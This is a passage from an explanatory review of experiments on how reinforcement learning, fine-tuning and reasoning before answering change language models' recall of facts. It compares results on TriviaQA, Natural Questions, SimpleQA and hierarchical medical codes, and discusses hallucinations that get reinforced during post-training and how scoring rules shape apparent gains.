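The researchers sorted the training questions by how often the model had answered them correctly in 128 attempts, then trained separate models on equal numbers of questions from each group. Surprisingly, training only on questions the model had never answered correctly, which make up about 18% of the data, produced 83% of the full gain. Training only on questions it had answered correctly 3 to 64 times produced 70%, and training only on those it had answered correctly 65 or more times produced 31%.

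These percentages don't add up to 100 because they come from separate runs, so the 83% for the hardest questions is not their share of the total gain. Training on each group taught the model much the same thing, and training on the hardest questions worked best. A question with no right answer in 128 samples can still produce one during training. If the chance per sample is 1%, the 40 samples drawn over eight epochs, five per epoch, will include at least one right answer about a third of the time, and that answer will usually get the largest possible weight.

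### Recall or answer conventions

Some of this gain could come from learning what kinds of answers match a question set's references. The judge accepts differences in wording, but it can still reject an answer that interprets an ambiguous question differently from the reference or is less specific. Training on 10,000 examples from Natural Questions could teach a model which interpretations the dataset's annotators preferred.

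After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.1% on Natural Questions, almost the same as the 34.6% that Qwen2.5-72B scored without it. Larger models generally store many more facts, so the 72-billion-parameter model must have missed many questions for reasons other than not knowing the answers. One may be the prompt, which told the models to be "as concise as possible". In the *PROOF* tests, a similar instruction sharply lowered another Qwen2.5 model's accuracy. Reinforcement learning may have reversed some of the accuracy loss caused by the prompt.

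Transfer between question sets is the best evidence that the gains from training don't come only from learning a set's conventions. Yang and colleagues trained models on one set and tested them on another, after removing facts the two shared. Accuracy rose for nearly all combinations except those involving SimpleQA. Search queries, quiz questions and Wikidata templates have different conventions, so a gain that carries over probably includes better recall.

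*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) helps to show how much carries over. Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons before answering, on TriviaQA alone. A reply earned 1 point for an exact match and 0.5 if it contained the answer among other words, with a small deduction for the wrong format. Besides exact match, they used a looser score, in which a second model extracted the reply's single final answer and counted it as right if it contained a reference answer.

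| Question set | Exact match, before → after | Looser score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5 → 63.6 | 60.1 → 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 6.0 → 18.2 | 30.7 → 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 7.5 → 17.0 | 25.5 → 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 1.8 → 3.3 | 3.5 → 4.1 |

On TriviaQA, exact match rose by 27 points and the looser score by 10, so almost two-thirds of the apparent gain came from shorter, cleaner answers. The looser score rose by about four points on Natural Questions and two on HotpotQA, while the gain on SimpleQA was too small to rule out chance. Training and testing on the same dataset would therefore overstate the general improvement in recall, but part of the improvement carried over to other kinds of questions.

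Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*. They trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct on questions it could not answer, about facts that were probably missing from its pre-training because the subject and answer never appeared together in large text collections. They then tested it on other types of fact whose subjects and answers often appear together, using only questions it had failed to answer in three attempts before training. Accuracy rose from 0% to 10.1% with reinforcement learning and to 1.0% with supervised fine-tuning.

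The starting score is 0% because the researchers chose questions that the model got wrong, and any change to the model would make it answer a few of them correctly by luck. The 1.0% score after supervised fine-tuning shows roughly how many. The remaining gain of nine points is good evidence that reinforcement learning can help a model recall stored facts that it didn't practise during that training. The model still failed to recall about nine in ten of the test facts, though, and the text collections may differ from its actual training data.

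The two groups disagree about why reinforcement learning works better. Both tried a simpler method that repeatedly samples answers, keeps the right ones and fine-tunes on them, without penalizing wrong ones. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, this method fell well short of reinforcement learning, and they concluded that the penalty matters. Zhang and colleagues got 9.6% with it, practically the same as with full reinforcement learning. The results may differ because Yang and colleagues collected new samples once per pass through the data, while Zhang and colleagues did so for every batch. When Zhang and colleagues collected samples only once, at the start, the simpler method reached 2.4%.

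### Reasoning before the answer

Letting a model reason before it answers also changes what it can recall. Gekhman and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, so each model's stored facts stayed the same. They tested the models on SimpleQA Verified and on 1,000 questions generated from Wikidata. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets. The gain often grew as *k* increased towards 100, and in some cases the score nearly doubled.

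This differs from the result for reinforcement learning on direct answers, where more samples closed the gap, and suggests that reasoning can help a model recall facts it would almost never produce if it answered at once. Reasoning helped weaker models more.

Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation, as the filler test with "Let me think." showed. Filler also raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the Wikidata questions from 45.7% to 55.4%. On SimpleQA Verified, more filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens, but beyond that it lowered scores. Filler never helped as much as real reasoning, so the content must matter too.

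To test the content of the reasoning, the researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest into the prompt with reasoning switched off. This short list recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name. It correctly named Birendra when the prompt listed the nine earlier kings, but named the seventh king when the prompt contained filler of the same length. Mentioning related facts apparently makes the right one easier to retrieve.

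The facts in a model's reasoning come from the same unreliable memory as its answers, so some of them are false. A model with web search checked each one. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On the Wikidata questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions would produce more false facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared replies to the same question. The gap shrank but did not disappear, which suggests that false facts in the reasoning themselves make a wrong answer more likely.

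Models that have learned to reason about mathematics don't necessarily reason well about facts. Ma and Hewitt found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised four reasoning models' scores on TriviaQA and Natural Questions by an average of 0.8 points, while three of the four did slightly worse on mathematics. Leaving the reasoning empty had a larger effect on GPT-OSS-20B, whose looser score on TriviaQA fell from 60.1% to 45.2%. That drop may be partly artificial, because the model rarely saw empty reasoning in training. A model with 1.5 billion parameters gained only about one point from reasoning, probably because it has few facts to recall.

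Reasoning should help most with facts that belong to an ordered system. Zhang and colleagues compared eight instruction-tuned models with reasoning versions from the same developers. In one test, the models had to choose the meaning of a medical code, such as 57.95, which stands for replacing a urinary catheter. A reasoning model tends to go from the chapter to the group of codes and then to the procedure. DeepSeek-V3 answered 54.1% of these questions correctly, and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, answered 77.8%. When the prompt told both models to work through the hierarchy, they scored 71.7% and 79.2%. DeepSeek-V3 evidently had many of the facts but did not recall them without that instruction.

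The researchers also ran this test on a base model. The table gives the percentage of right answers for versions of Qwen2.5-32B with three prompts.

| Version | Answer only | Free explanation | Work through the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 22.1 | 33.2 | 40.4 |
| Trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning | 37.5 | 38.0 | 44.7 |
| Instruction-tuned | 37.9 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| Reasoning | 48.2 | 51.3 | 50.5 |

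The base model scored 22.1%, no better than guessing among four options, but it scored 40.4% with a more helpful prompt. This narrowed its gap with the instruction-tuned version from 16 points to less than seven. Prompts can't add medical codes to the weights, so the base model already had much of the knowledge that post-training seemed to add. The released versions differ in more than one stage of training, so we can't attribute the remaining gap to reinforcement learning alone.

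Training a model to reason about facts can reinforce false statements, because the reward usually depends only on the final answer. If the answer is right, GRPO makes the whole reply more likely, including any false statements in the reasoning. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models learn such statements as facts. They trained six open models and collected false statements from replies that had earned a reward. They turned each one into a multiple-choice question, with the false statement and three other plausible answers as options, and checked how often later versions of the model chose the false statement.

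The share rose by 4.8 points on average. For false statements from questions outside the training data, it rose by only 0.2 points, so general changes in the model can't explain the effect. The effect was the same whether or not the model had corrected the statement later in its reasoning. It was strongest for hard questions, probably because the few right replies to them get the largest weights. Choosing an option is easier than volunteering it, so the models would not necessarily state these falsehoods in an ordinary answer. But their probability of writing them also rose after the training step and stayed higher.

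### Why one run can lower some scores and raise others

In the 2024 fine-tuning experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, one run does both. The table follows the model trained only on unknown facts from its peak to the end of training, and splits the test questions by how well the base model could answer them.

| Before fine-tuning | At the peak | After 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 95.6% | 55.8% |
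| Maybe known | 52.9% | 36.6% |
| Weakly known | 6.5% | 12.2% |
| Unknown | 0.6% | 3.2% |

Accuracy would collapse on a set of well-known facts, but on a set of weakly known or unknown facts it would more than double, from about 2.5% to 6%. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a model can only get worse at questions it always answers correctly and can only improve on those it never does. Almost any disturbance to how the model ranks its answers will therefore produce this pattern. This makes easy question sets better for detecting losses and hard ones better for detecting gains.

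Reinforcement learning on factual questions moves right answers up the model's ranking of possible answers. It helps most when the right answers already rank just below the top, which is why a small model can gain 15 points on Natural Questions and nothing on SimpleQA. A fact that appears only a few times in the training text, such as the area of a lake, may drop in the ranking during supervised fine-tuning, and later training on quiz questions may not restore it. The same model could then score higher than its base version on TriviaQA but lower on questions about areas, as the instruction tax for Gemma 3 suggests. If the model also learns to write out intermediate steps, its HotpotQA score can rise even though it stores no more facts.

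Whether training appears to help can also depend on the scoring rule, even on a single question set. In the runs by Atmakuru and Goyal, accuracy on new TriviaQA questions rose by about three points on average, but the models also became less likely to choose "none of the above" over the false statements they had produced. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 40 incorrectly, and declines 20. If it answers 43 correctly and 50 incorrectly after such training, and declines seven, its accuracy rises by three points, but its score on a test that deducts a point for each wrong answer drops from 0 to −7.
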